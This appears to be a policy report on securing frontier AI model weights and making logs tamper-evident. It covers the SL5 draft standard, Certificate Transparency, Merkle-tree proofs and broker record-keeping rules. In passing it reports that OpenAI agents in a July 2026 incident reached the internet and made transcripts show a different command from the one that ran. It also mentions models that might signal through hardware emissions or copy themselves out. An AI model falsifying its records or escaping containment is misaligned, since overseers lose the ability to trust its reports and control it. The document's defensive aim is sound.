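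RAND's most ambitious proposal for SL5 is to bind the weights to the hardware. It builds on the hardware security module, a device that stores a cryptographic key and uses it on request without ever revealing it. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, protect their most important keys this way. An AI version would hold the model itself. It could answer prompts and perform limited fine-tuning, but it would have no function for outputting the weights. Stealing them would therefore require physical access to the device and a way through its tamper-proof case.

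In 2024 RAND knew of no such device. Scale is one obstacle, since a key fits in a few hundred bytes, while a large model fills terabytes across many chips that constantly exchange data. It is also unclear how to copy the weights onto new devices when demand rises, or how to stop them leaking through the results of fine-tuning. A regulator can't sensibly require equipment that nobody sells, but it could require developers to write these features into their chip orders, as the SL5 draft already asks.

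### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that began work in March 2025, published version 0.1 of its draft standard in March 2026. Its technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier companies, government specialists and data centre operators. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to do so.

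Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker as an operation resembling 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure behind them. They mainly have in mind a defending company that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it would lose less by strictly isolating the model than it would today.

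The draft is an "overlay" on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many of the catalogue's controls have blanks for the organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills them and adds guidance. Organisations that already follow the catalogue can therefore see what SL5 would add. One control, for example, restricts unescorted entry to people with an authorisation of the organisation's choosing. The SL5 version sets this to the highest of five vetting levels and requires two people vetted to that level to be present at all times. The draft covers 43 controls in 10 of the catalogue's 20 families.

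#### Why buildings, chips and people come first

The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. A developer can change its password rules in a week, but it can't quickly convert an ordinary data centre to meet the US government's rules for handling its most sensitive intelligence. The rules call for walls, floor and ceiling without gaps, shielding against radio signals, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. All equipment has to be wired. Racks that hold the weights need their own shielding, partly because an advanced model might learn to send messages through its hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

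Chips have a similar timetable. Chipmakers have to build in security features before the design goes to manufacture, so a developer that asks for them once the chips are on sale is years too late. Staffing is also slow, because the developer has to sort every job into one of the five vetting levels, run background checks modelled on the form for US security clearances, and repeat them every 13 to 18 months.

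Because of this order of work, the draft contains no controls from the catalogue's families on audit and accountability, which covers logs, or on incident response. It mentions tamper-evident logging once, in connection with checks on the code that chips run. A law copied from version 0.1 would therefore require very secure buildings but set hardly any rules on records. Later versions are to build on existing government baselines, which do include logging.

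#### The network and its enclaves

An SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the few systems that need direct access to them. Code must be tested and signed before it enters an enclave, and nobody can write or try out code interactively inside one. Experiments that AI models design and run take place elsewhere on the network, in confined machines. The repository that OpenAI's agents used to get online in July would have had no internet connection on such a network. The draft counts a model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, but it doesn't yet include measures aimed specifically at such models.

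Each enclave must stay within one building and have a hardware cap on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues let the company set the cap and list the right threshold as an open question. One of their suggestions for saving bandwidth is to remove a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Removing it could seriously hinder investigators, because METR relied on such reasoning to work out the goals of OpenAI's agents. A rule that adopted both the cap and this suggestion would have to require the developer to log the reasoning inside the enclave and let investigators read it there.

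Any data too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. This could make it impractical to train one model across several sites, which normally exchange data constantly. The draft raises the possibility of sites synchronising once a day by courier. It leaves open whether any long-distance link, even with several encryption devices in a row, can keep out a leading state. If one could, the restriction might be unnecessary.

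The draft acknowledges two other uncertainties. Private background checks may not be good enough to find a state's agents, in which case developers would need the government's help. And nobody can yet reliably detect training data that an attacker has altered to sabotage a model. The draft therefore requires companies to quarantine and screen all outside data, but acknowledges that this won't stop a sophisticated attacker.

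### Know-how outside the weights

In July 2026, RAND extended its scale to developers' know-how, which it calls algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and defined five levels of protection against the same five classes of attacker. These levels supplement the ones for weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

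The defences are different, however, because an egress limit is useless against a thief who needs only a few lines of code. The experts in this study rated theft through human spying or staff lapses as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The central defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing up knowledge so that few people or machines hold a complete insight. At the top two levels, this could mean isolated offices, limits on remote work, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

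Rules that cover only model weights don't protect the know-how used to train a model. Someone who steals that know-how still needs data and computing power to train one, which a large state may well have but a criminal gang is unlikely to have. Weights-only rules are therefore more effective against criminals than against the states that SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop.

That doesn't mean the law should demand equal protection for weights and insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that choice to companies and suggest that a company might reasonably combine level 4 for weights with level 2 for insights. Limits on what researchers may say would also burden ordinary scientific work much more than securing servers does, and they could discourage staff from raising safety concerns with outsiders. The first three levels carry less of that risk because they consist mostly of familiar practices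 such as classifying documents and dividing up networks.

### The scale as a basis for regulation

#### Can anyone reach SL5?

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts disagreed about what it would take. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, which depends on chips that do not exist yet. The Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were only at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

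A law that demanded SL5 now would therefore either ban frontier development or go unenforced. The Task Force proposes that developers start on the buildings, chip orders and vetting today and decide later whether to turn the full system on. A legislator could require this preparation, and an inspector could check it, since construction plans and chip contracts are easy to request.

#### What it would cost

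Neither document estimates the cost of SL5. Staff costs are the easiest part to estimate. At an assumed $500,000 each per year, the 100 security staff of SL4 would cost $50 million a year, or 5% of a $1 billion annual research and development budget. Special buildings and custom chips would probably cost far more.

Slower research may be the bigger obstacle. RAND says that many current tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings already break the SL3 rules, because they need full access to the weights. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the SL4 review because it relies on too much outside code. At SL5, engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault. A company that accepted these limits alone would fall behind its rivals, which is an argument for a binding rule that covers all of them, though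 such a rule wouldn't help against competitors in countries without it.

RAND replies that each level links a set of security measures to a likely result, and that someone else has to decide whether a given model justifies the expense. This is fair, but a law that adopts the scale must also specify which models need which level.

#### Do the controls measure resistance to attack?

An organisation can implement every control on a list and still lose its secrets. RAND names US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the victims of severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes how researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI. Breaking into a company isn't the same as reaching its weights, but the case suggests that an attacker's size is a weaker guide to its abilities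 now that AI models can do much of the work.

That is a problem for a scale built on expert scores from 2024. If AI makes zero-days easy to obtain, criminal groups may soon be able to carry out attacks that only states could before, and the SL3 measures would no longer stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop. RAND expected the feasibility of attacks to change and its lists to need correction. The law could therefore name only the class of attacker and leave the measures to a document that experts can update.

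RAND also warned that its benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and some of the details support that warning. For SL3, RAND gives 1% of the weights a year as an example of a total output limit, but it also suggests a monthly quota of one gigabyte per researcher, with 50 accounts as an example. Together those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. For SL5, it asks for a case that meets Security Level 6 of a federal standard that has only four levels. Such errors do little harm in advice to engineers, but in a statute they would create loopholes or impossible requirements.

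Attack tests come closer to measuring what a regulator cares about. At SL4, software inside the protected system constantly tries to get data out, and people also try by hand. The SL5 draft includes exfiltration tests too, but doesn't say how often companies should run them. A failed test proves that a weakness exists, but passing is weaker evidence of security because no red team has $1 billion and several years to spend. A good test might be fairly convincing for SL3, but for SL5 it can only rule out the easier attacks.

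#### Who could certify it?

Under the SL5 draft, a company certifies its own facilities through its chief security officer or a site manager. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Whoever signs works for the company, which would have to stop its research if they refused. RAND also thought government accreditation unnecessary for SL5, but it was writing for companies that had chosen to protect themselves. A company under a legal duty has more reason to assess itself leniently.

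NIST, which owns the underlying catalogue, is not an obvious certifier either. It is preparing its own overlays for AI systems, but it states that they are voluntary. They are also designed for a much lower level of security. For predictive AI, NIST (2026) assumes a system of "moderate impact", the middle of three federal categories, rather than one that a state would spend $1 billion to break into.

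Commercial auditors could probably check the first three levels, which consist largely of practices they already inspect elsewhere. The top two levels require people who know how state intelligence services attack, and SL4 alone requires each developer to employ at least ten staff with such experience. Much of what these people know is secret, so a credible SL5 certificate would probably have to come from, or at least involve, the government agencies that carry out such attacks.

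## Certificate Transparency and how a log can be made tamper-evident

The SL5 draft leaves logging to later versions, but engineers have run tamper-evident logs on a large scale since 2013. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Anyone can check that the operator of a log hasn't removed or changed an entry. An AI developer's logs can't be public because they contain secrets, but the same mathematics would work for them.

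### The DigiNotar break-in

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file confirming that the site's encryption key belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these files. Browsers trust several hundred authorities, and any of them can issue a certificate for any site, so an intruder who takes over one can impersonate almost any website.

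In 2011 an intruder issued false certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues investigated the case for DigiNotar and the Dutch interior ministry and reported their findings in *Black Tulip* (2012). The intruder entered the outer network on 17 June, reached the part with the certificate servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July and soon believed it had contained the damage. But on 28 August someone published a false certificate for google.com that DigiNotar had never revoked. Attackers had used it for weeks to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

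Investigators could not establish what had happened from DigiNotar's own logs. The company generally kept the logs on the same servers whose activity they recorded. The intruder had full administrative rights on those servers, and investigators found signs of tampering. They could draw only tentative conclusions from suspicious entries and none from the absence of such entries. DigiNotar also had no secure central network logging, according to the interim report quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but could not confirm that the list was complete, so nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers.

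DigiNotar went bankrupt in September 2011. In *Certificate Transparency*, an article on the system Google built in response, Ben Laurie writes that the loss of trust in DigiNotar temporarily stopped the Dutch from buying and selling cars or clearing customs electronically.

### Who runs the logs and who watches them

Certificate Transparency makes it hard to use a false certificate in secret, though it doesn't prevent an authority from issuing one. The authority submits each new certificate to one or more logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate within a fixed time. Browsers reject certificates that lack the required timestamps, so an attacker has to either publish the false certificate or corrupt the logs as well. Google opened the first log in March 2013, and Chrome and Apple began requiring logging for new certificates in 2018, according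 to Certificate Transparency's *Our Story*.

Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert and Let's Encrypt all run logs, and the last two are also certificate authorities. Let's Encrypt submits every certificate it issues, according to its *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*, and DigiCert announced that it would log all its public certificates, including test ones, from June 2026. An authority can therefore run a log that contains its own certificates. This is acceptable only because outsiders don't have to trust the authority's account of what the log contains.

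Website owners can spot certificates they didn't order, and monitoring services alert them to new entries. In 2017 the logs showed that the US certificate authority Symantec had wrongly issued thousands of certificates, and all the major browsers and operating systems eventually stopped trusting it. Other monitors check the logs rather than the certificates. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes software that tests in near real time whether each log is available, includes the certificates it promised to include and remains consistent. Chrome's security engineers aim to respond to any incident within 24 hours.

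A log that fails these tests can lose its place quickly. Under Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*, Chrome may remove a log at any time and for any reason. Three cases show how this works:

- In 2016 the Spanish operator Izenpe turned out to have reused its log's signing key for testing and accidentally produced two conflicting versions of the log. It was eventually disqualified.
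- In July 2025 Chrome retired a DigiCert log after unrecoverable errors. Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, explained that existing certificates would still work if they also carried a timestamp from a log that Chrome hadn't retired.
- The same month, Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, reported missing pieces in a new Cloudflare log and withdrew the company's application to have Chrome accept it and its sister logs.

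Chrome can stop trusting a log without breaking websites because their certificates carry timestamps from more than one log. A regulator could not so easily shut down an AI developer's only access log, so it would need another penalty.

### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length. Certificate Transparency uses SHA-256, which produces 32-byte hashes. The same input always gives the same hash, even a slight change to the input gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

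In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 3, its new hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. The forger can correct entry 4, but this changes entry 4's hash, so they must also correct every later entry. This changes the last hash in the log, so anyone who kept a copy of the original can detect the edit by comparing the two.

However, a chain is slow to check. The company may have to supply nearly a million hashes, or about 32 megabytes, to prove that an early entry belongs to a chain of a million entries.

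### A Merkle tree with four entries

A Merkle tree shortens the proof by hashing entries in pairs, then pairs of pairs, until one hash remains. Suppose the log of access to a model's weights has four entries:

1. 09:00, account A opens the weight store.
2. 09:05, account A runs an evaluation.
3. 09:20, account B copies 40 gigabytes.
4. 09:45, account B logs out.

Write H for the hash function and || for joining data end to end. The hash of entry 3 is c = H(0 || entry 3), the hash of the second pair is R = H(1 || c || d), and the final hash, called the root, is H(1 || L || R). The 0 and 1 are marker bytes that stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. At 11:00, somebody changes "40 gigabytes" to "4 gigabytes":

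| Hash | Computed from | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| a | Entry 1 | Same |
| b | Entry 2 | Same |
| c | Entry 3 | **Different** |
| d | Entry 4 | Same |
| L | a and b | Same |
| R | c and d | **Different** |
| Root | L and R | **Different** |

The root therefore depends on every entry. The operator signs the root, the number of entries and the time together to produce a signed tree head. If the company gives an auditor a signed tree head at 10:00 and later alters an entry it covers, the log will no longer match that tree head, and the signature prevents the company from denying that it issued the earlier root.

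#### Proving that an entry is in the log

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is part of the tree. For entry 3, the company gives the auditor the entry, d and L. The auditor computes c from the entry, R from c and d, and the root from L and R, then compares that root with the signed tree head. The auditor does not see the other three entries.

The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. Twenty levels can hold 2^20 = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of one million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. A proof for a log of one billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

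#### Proving that nobody rewrote the log

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log contains all of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the log had four entries at 10:00 and has six by noon. The new root is the hash of the old root joined to x, the combined hash of entries 5 and 6. The company sends x to the auditor, who joins it to the root received at 10:00 and hashes the two together. If the result matches the root in the new signed tree head, the first four entries are unchanged. If the company had altered entry 3, it could not find an x that produced a match.

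When the older log's size isn't so convenient, the proof needs more hashes, up to the number of levels plus one. For a log of a million entries, that is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

#### Two versions of the same log

An operator could still keep two versions of a log, each passing its own consistency checks, and show them to different people. In the original specification, *Certificate Transparency*, Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) expected log users to exchange signed tree heads, a practice called gossip. Two conflicting heads signed by the same operator would prove the deception. But in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) acknowledged that gossip methods were still under development and that users had to treat each log as a trusted third party in the meantime.

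This should be easier to solve for AI developers, because only a few authorities would receive the tree heads. If a developer reported to both California and the EU's AI Office, for example, they could check in seconds whether they had received the same tree heads.

### Destroying old keys

A company also needs to protect a log from an intruder who takes over the machine that writes it. The usual way to authenticate an entry is to compute a code from the entry and a secret key. An intruder who finds the key can rewrite old entries and compute valid codes for them.

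*Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) describes how to stop an intruder from forging earlier log entries by changing the key regularly. At the end of each period, the machine uses a one-way function to compute the next key from the current one, then destroys the current one. An intruder who arrives at 14:00 finds only the 14:00 key and can't use it to work out the earlier ones. A verifier who has safely stored the first key can compute all the later keys and check every entry. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that takes little computation and also makes the earlier entries unreadable to the intruder.

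This property, called forward security, protects only what the machine recorded before the intruder took control. At DigiNotar, it might have preserved traces of the intruder's arrival. It would have done less to protect the record of the false certificates, because the intruder had reached the part of the network that held the servers nine days before issuing the first one.

It also doesn't protect the log from the company, because whoever holds the first key can compute all the others and write a false history from the beginning. The company could give that key to an outside verifier and keep no copy, but then the verifier could forge entries too. A tree head avoids this problem because its holder can use it to check the log but not to forge entries.

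### Lodging the latest hash outside the company

A hash chain or a Merkle tree gives no protection if the company holds the only copy of the latest hash. The company could quickly change an entry, recompute the hashes and sign the new root. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built and signed a tree of 100,000 records in 97 milliseconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor. At that rate, a forger could rebuild a log of a million entries in about a second.

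Depositing the log's root hash with someone else, known as "anchoring", fixes the log's contents up to that moment. Anything recorded since the last deposit can still be rewritten without detection, so more frequent deposits leave less of the log exposed. Storing one root hash a minute would take only about 17 megabytes a year, excluding signatures, so there is little reason to deposit it less often.

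Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, compare several places to anchor an AI agent's log. They favour a public blockchain for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party. They estimate that depositing a root after every 100 events would cost $6,885 per 100,000 events on the main Ethereum network and $2.30 on a network built on top of it. For parties that have agreed on an auditor, they say a transparency log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler. For a company's internal audits, they think a hash chain on write-once storage, familiar from US securities law, is enough.

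A law could name the body that holds the log's roots, so a regulated developer would not need a blockchain. Depositing each root with two bodies, such as the regulator and an independent timestamping service, would also protect the developer if the regulator lost or altered its copy.

### Missing and false entries

None of these methods can show that the company logged every event. If an administrator copies the weights with a tool that doesn't write to the log, every proof is still valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their design goals.

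Certificate Transparency largely avoids the problem of missing entries because browsers reject unlogged certificates. AI developers have no equivalent of the browser, but they could build one. The weight store could release a file only after the log had returned a signed receipt, and the software that runs agents' commands could wait for a receipt too. An intruder who bypassed these checkpoints would still leave no entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, but have not built, a checkpoint that runs inside a trusted execution environment, which would let an outsider verify that it runs the published code.

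An entry can also be false when written. A certificate log accepts a false certificate if a recognised authority signed it, so someone else has to notice the fraud. In the July 2026 incident, some of OpenAI's agents made transcripts show one command while a different one ran, and hashing those transcripts would only have preserved the wrong command. Outside timestamps can help detect false dates. In 2017, for example, Certificate Transparency revealed that the Chinese authority WoSign had backdated certificates.

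Sequence numbers help reveal missing entries. Beshane's system numbers records consecutively and refuses to reopen a log that has a gap. This detects a record removed from the middle, but not an event that was never logged, because that event never received a number. Removing records from the end also leaves no gap. If a log of 1,000 records is cut to the first 950, the numbering still looks complete, and only an outside copy of a later number or root reveals the loss.

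Independent sensors record the same activity as the log, but from another place. If the access log shows that an account copied 4 gigabytes and a meter on the outgoing network line shows 40, investigators know something is wrong. The hardware that enforces an egress limit could serve as this meter. A sensor helps only if an intruder can't take over both it and the log. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate hardware device but could supply almost no records of when staff had activated them. Investigators had to infer when the keys were active from lists of revoked certificates, which the servers could have signed only while a key was active. With a log kept by the device itself, they might have been able to rule out some of the servers.

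Outsiders' records can fill further gaps. Browsers had sent DigiNotar requests to check whether the false Google certificate was still valid. These came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, and gave investigators a rough measure of the attack. The intruder had also used an outside machine as a relay, and its logs contained an internet address that had once connected directly to DigiNotar, apparently by mistake. An AI developer's cloud providers, customers and network suppliers hold similar records, but these would not show an employee copying weights onto a drive inside the building.

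Certificate Transparency also has the advantage that a website owner can easily recognise a false certificate for its own site, whereas few outsiders could tell from an AI developer's log whether an employee had good reason to read a weight file. AI logs would therefore need inspectors who know how the developer works, as well as software that checks hashes.

### Recording what AI agents do

Bindschaedler and colleagues apply these methods to agents. Their recorder stores eight kinds of information about each action:

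- what the model proposed to do
- which automated rules checked it
- whether a person approved it
- what actually ran
- what changed as a result
- which sources the agent had used
- which version of the code was running
- which other agent, if any, had delegated the task

The structure makes the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for the relevant safety check returned 79 results, one of which was correct. A search of the structured fields returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote both the scenario and the queries, so an investigator facing an unfamiliar incident should expect less precise results.

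They also tried to tamper with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A simple hash chain did not detect edits to the final event or its deletion, because no later entry contained its hash. Adding Merkle trees detected these too. Only anchoring exposed a second version of the log. These results mainly confirm that the software implements the mathematics correctly, since the attacks were the kinds it was designed to detect.

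The recorder deliberately leaves out the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that reasoning varies between models and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that suppliers may forbid customers to log it. These are good reasons for a company that rents its model, but weaker ones for a frontier developer, which owns its models and may need the reasoning in an investigation. The developer could encrypt and store the reasoning and include only its hash in the tree.

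#### What the logging costs

| System and setting | Median time per record | Storage or capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues, ordinary log | 20 microseconds | 272 bytes per event |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues, full system | 48 microseconds | 512 bytes per event |
| Beshane, signed but not yet safely on disk | 142 microseconds | About 27,000 records a second |
| Beshane, safely on disk before the system replies | 16 milliseconds | About 240 records a second |

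The two systems do different work on different machines, so comparisons within each system are more meaningful than comparisons between them. Hashing adds very little time to an agent's action, which often takes seconds. The slow part is waiting for the record to be safely written to disk. Without this wait, a crash can erase the record of an action that has already happened, possibly the one that caused the crash. Beshane's receipts therefore show whether the record had been saved when the system replied.

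Adding workers can't speed up Beshane's durable log, because records must enter it one at a time. If 1,200 agents each took one action a second, a developer would need to run about five such logs in parallel or save records in groups, which would make each agent wait slightly longer. At 512 bytes per event, these agents would produce about 53 gigabytes of records a day. The test events were short, so complete transcripts would take up much more space.

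Regulators should treat claims that logging has no performance overhead with caution. Beshane reports that the released prototype of an earlier version of the system did not reproduce the performance claimed in its paper. Both systems are still research prototypes, and neither has been tested at the scale of a frontier developer.

### A regulator that holds only hashes

The regulator can check the logs later without storing any of the developer's secrets. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the tree covers short records that contain a hash of each event's contents, along with details such as the time and the tool used. The contents are encrypted and stored separately. A developer could send the regulator a signed tree head every minute and keep everything else.

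If an audit trigger later gave inspectors access to, say, three events, the developer would hand over those three records, their contents and a proof of about 640 bytes for each. The inspectors would hash the contents, use the proof to compute the root and compare it with the root they had received on the day. Each event has its own encryption key, so the developer can unlock these three without revealing the rest. If the developer withheld a fourth event that the inspectors asked for, they would still know from its sequence number that a record existed.

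Some information can still leak. Anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can derive the key for every event in it, so a law would need to limit what inspectors can demand. Beshane also warns that a hash does not hide contents that are easy to guess. If the only possible entries are "approved" and "refused", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.

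The same separation helps when a developer has to delete personal data. The developer can destroy the contents and their key but leave the hash in place, and the rest of the log will still pass every check. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that this may not satisfy EU privacy law, depending on circumstances such as whether the remaining details could identify someone.

A regulator with a complete set of hashes may find that the developer has deleted the documents they came from. A hash can confirm that a document is genuine, but it can't be used to recreate a deleted one. A rule that requires developers to lodge hashes must therefore also require them to keep the documents for a set period.

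## Record-keeping rules for US brokers and Chinese network operators

US brokers have worked under a record-keeping rule since 1948. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sets out which records a broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself) must keep, for how long, in what form, and how quickly it must hand them over. China's Cybersecurity Law imposes shorter and vaguer duties on companies that run networks, including AI providers. Both are binding and combine logs, retention and official access, so they give some idea of how a similar rule would work for frontier developers.

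### What brokers must keep

Rule 17a-4, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* (eCFR), sets a separate retention period for each type of record.

| Records | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Core ledgers, such as the daily record of trades | 6 years |
| Communications about the firm's business, including internal memos; bank statements; contracts | 3 years |
| Terms of a customer's account | 6 years after the account closes |
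| Compliance manuals | 3 years after the firm stops using them |
| Reports of unauthorised access to customers' data, and the firm's response | 3 years |
| Articles of incorporation and minute books | Life of the firm and any successor |

Brokers must keep ledgers and communications "in an easily accessible place" for the first two years. This requirement mattered more when firms stored old paper records in warehouses, because a broker with electronic records must now be ready to provide any of them immediately, whatever their age. A broker that leaves the business must still keep its records until the retention periods end. An AI law would need the same provision for developers that go out of business.

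Brokers must also keep reports on unusual activity in customers' accounts for 18 months, though they may instead regenerate a report when a regulator asks for it. If the software has changed too much to do so, they must hand over the settings that produced the original. AI developers couldn't rely on regenerating a model's answers, and would have to keep them to show what the model answered. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which frontier models given identical inputs repeated their decisions only 50 to 96 per cent of the time.

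### Write-once storage or an audit trail

From 1997, brokers with electronic records had to use write-once storage, which nobody can overwrite or erase. The SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements* explains why the agency added an alternative in 2022. A broker may now use a system that allows changes if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every modification and deletion and, where applicable, who made it, and hold enough information to recreate the original record. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), this lets many firms use their ordinary business systems instead of a separate archive. Brokers had to comply from May 2023.

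Write-once storage suits access logs, because nobody has a good reason to edit an entry showing who opened a weight file. Staff often revise safety documents and model settings, so an audit trail suits those records better. It would show investigators which version applied on a given day.

Either way, the system must automatically verify that it stores records completely and accurately, and the broker needs a backup or equivalent. But the broker holds both the records and the audit trail, and the rule doesn't require it to lodge a hash with anyone else. An AI rule could add that requirement at little expense.

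### Access on request

The SEC, the industry's own regulatory bodies and state securities regulators can ask for a broker's records at any time, even if there has been no incident. The broker must produce them in a format that common software can read. A senior executive or an outside party must also promise in writing to supply the records if the firm fails to.

The duty extends to companies that store records for brokers. A cloud provider must promise to give the SEC access to a broker's records. Since January 2023 it can instead promise only to help and not obstruct, provided the broker can reach the records without the provider's involvement. A provider that has to decrypt the files first doesn't qualify.

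The industry association SIFMA wants to abolish these promises. In *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules* (2025), it told the SEC that the promises deter brokers from adopting secure modern technology and that some cloud providers refuse to sign them. Frontier developers also rent computing from cloud companies, which may hold some of the records of who accessed the model weights, so an access rule that covered only the developer could miss those records.

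### The messages that never reached the archive

In December 2021 the SEC began fining firms whose staff, including some supervisors and senior managers, had discussed business on unapproved apps and personal phones. The firms' archives contained only what passed through approved systems.

Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Collects $390 Million in Latest Crack Down on Off-Channel Communications* reports that 16 Wall Street firms settled for $1.1 billion in September 2022, an average of about $69 million each. Since fiscal year 2022, the SEC has brought 95 actions and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties, or about $24 million per action. Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties* puts the combined penalties from the SEC and the CFTC, the futures regulator, at nearly $3.6 billion. Firms also had to admit their failures and hire independent consultants to review their practices.

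The rule was easy to enforce because the SEC only had to show that required records were missing, not that the missing messages concealed fraud. SIFMA complains that firms got no credit for trying in good faith to prevent the problem. The size of the fines also mattered. The average SEC penalty was about 24 times the $1 million maximum per violation under California's SB 53.

The same gap would exist at an AI developer. Engineers could discuss a worrying alert in a private chat, or run a model on a machine outside the logged cluster. Software can prevent weights from being released without a log entry, but it can't make employees use the company's messaging system, so a regulator has to rely on penalties and witnesses to police conversations.

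The SEC has since criticized its own campaign. In an April 2026 statement, carried by the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it said the cases had identified no direct investor harm and were a misallocation of resources. This is a fair point about priorities but weak evidence that the missing messages were harmless, because nobody can search messages that no longer exist. The SEC had earlier called preserved records "the primary means of monitoring compliance" with securities law.

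AI regulators could face the same criticism. A missing log hurts nobody by itself, so large fines for it may look petty until an incident occurs. SIFMA proposes a safe harbour for firms with reasonable policies. That would make enforcement seem fairer, but the regulator would have to argue in every case over whether the firm's policies were reasonable.

### Whether prompts and reasoning are business records

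Part of the dispute comes from the requirement that brokers keep communications relating to their "business as such". The phrase has been in the rule since 1961 without a definition, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the SEC planned to issue a proposal in October 2026 to clarify or remove the phrase. The SEC labelled the project deregulatory.

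Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) noted in July 2026 that neither the SEC nor FINRA, the industry body that examines most brokers, had decided whether the phrase covers an AI prompt. Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, see compelling arguments both for treating a prompt as a mere command to software and for treating it like an electronic message or an internal memo. They suggest that cautious firms restrict business use to approved platforms that keep both prompts and outputs. FINRA's *GenAI* mentions storing prompt and output logs only as something firms may consider.

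SIFMA wants the SEC to exclude everything that goes into or comes out of an AI tool from its record-keeping rules, arguing that these aren't communications between natural persons. The exclusion would make sense for an employee who asks a chatbot to shorten an email, but much less for agents that place orders, because the instructions passing between them may be the only record of why a trade happened.

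Ren and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case. On day 1, a trading agent reads a falsified headline that Nvidia has received an upgrade, and stores the belief that the company's outlook is good. It buys shares on days 3 and 5, and a loss on day 9 prompts a review. A reviewer could find the purchases in the order records, but would need the agent's inputs and the changes to its memory to trace them back to the headline. Rule 17a-4 doesn't make clear whether a broker has to keep either.

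They treat the agent's written reasoning as a claim to test against other records. That is a reason to read it sceptically but not to delete it, because investigators need both the explanation and the actions to compare them.

The term fits a frontier developer even less well. When an agent attacks a server during an internal test, its reasoning isn't correspondence with a customer, and the developer could argue that it isn't a business communication. A law for developers should therefore name the records it requires, including prompts, reasoning, tool calls and changes to an agent's memory.

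### China's six-month rule and access for the police

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to monitor and record the operation of their networks and any security incidents. They must keep the relevant logs for at least six months, the same minimum the EU sets for high-risk AI systems. They must also give technical support and assistance to police and state security bodies that are protecting national security or investigating crimes. The logging and assistance duties were in Articles 21 and 28 of the original text, but amendments in force since January 2026 changed the numbering.

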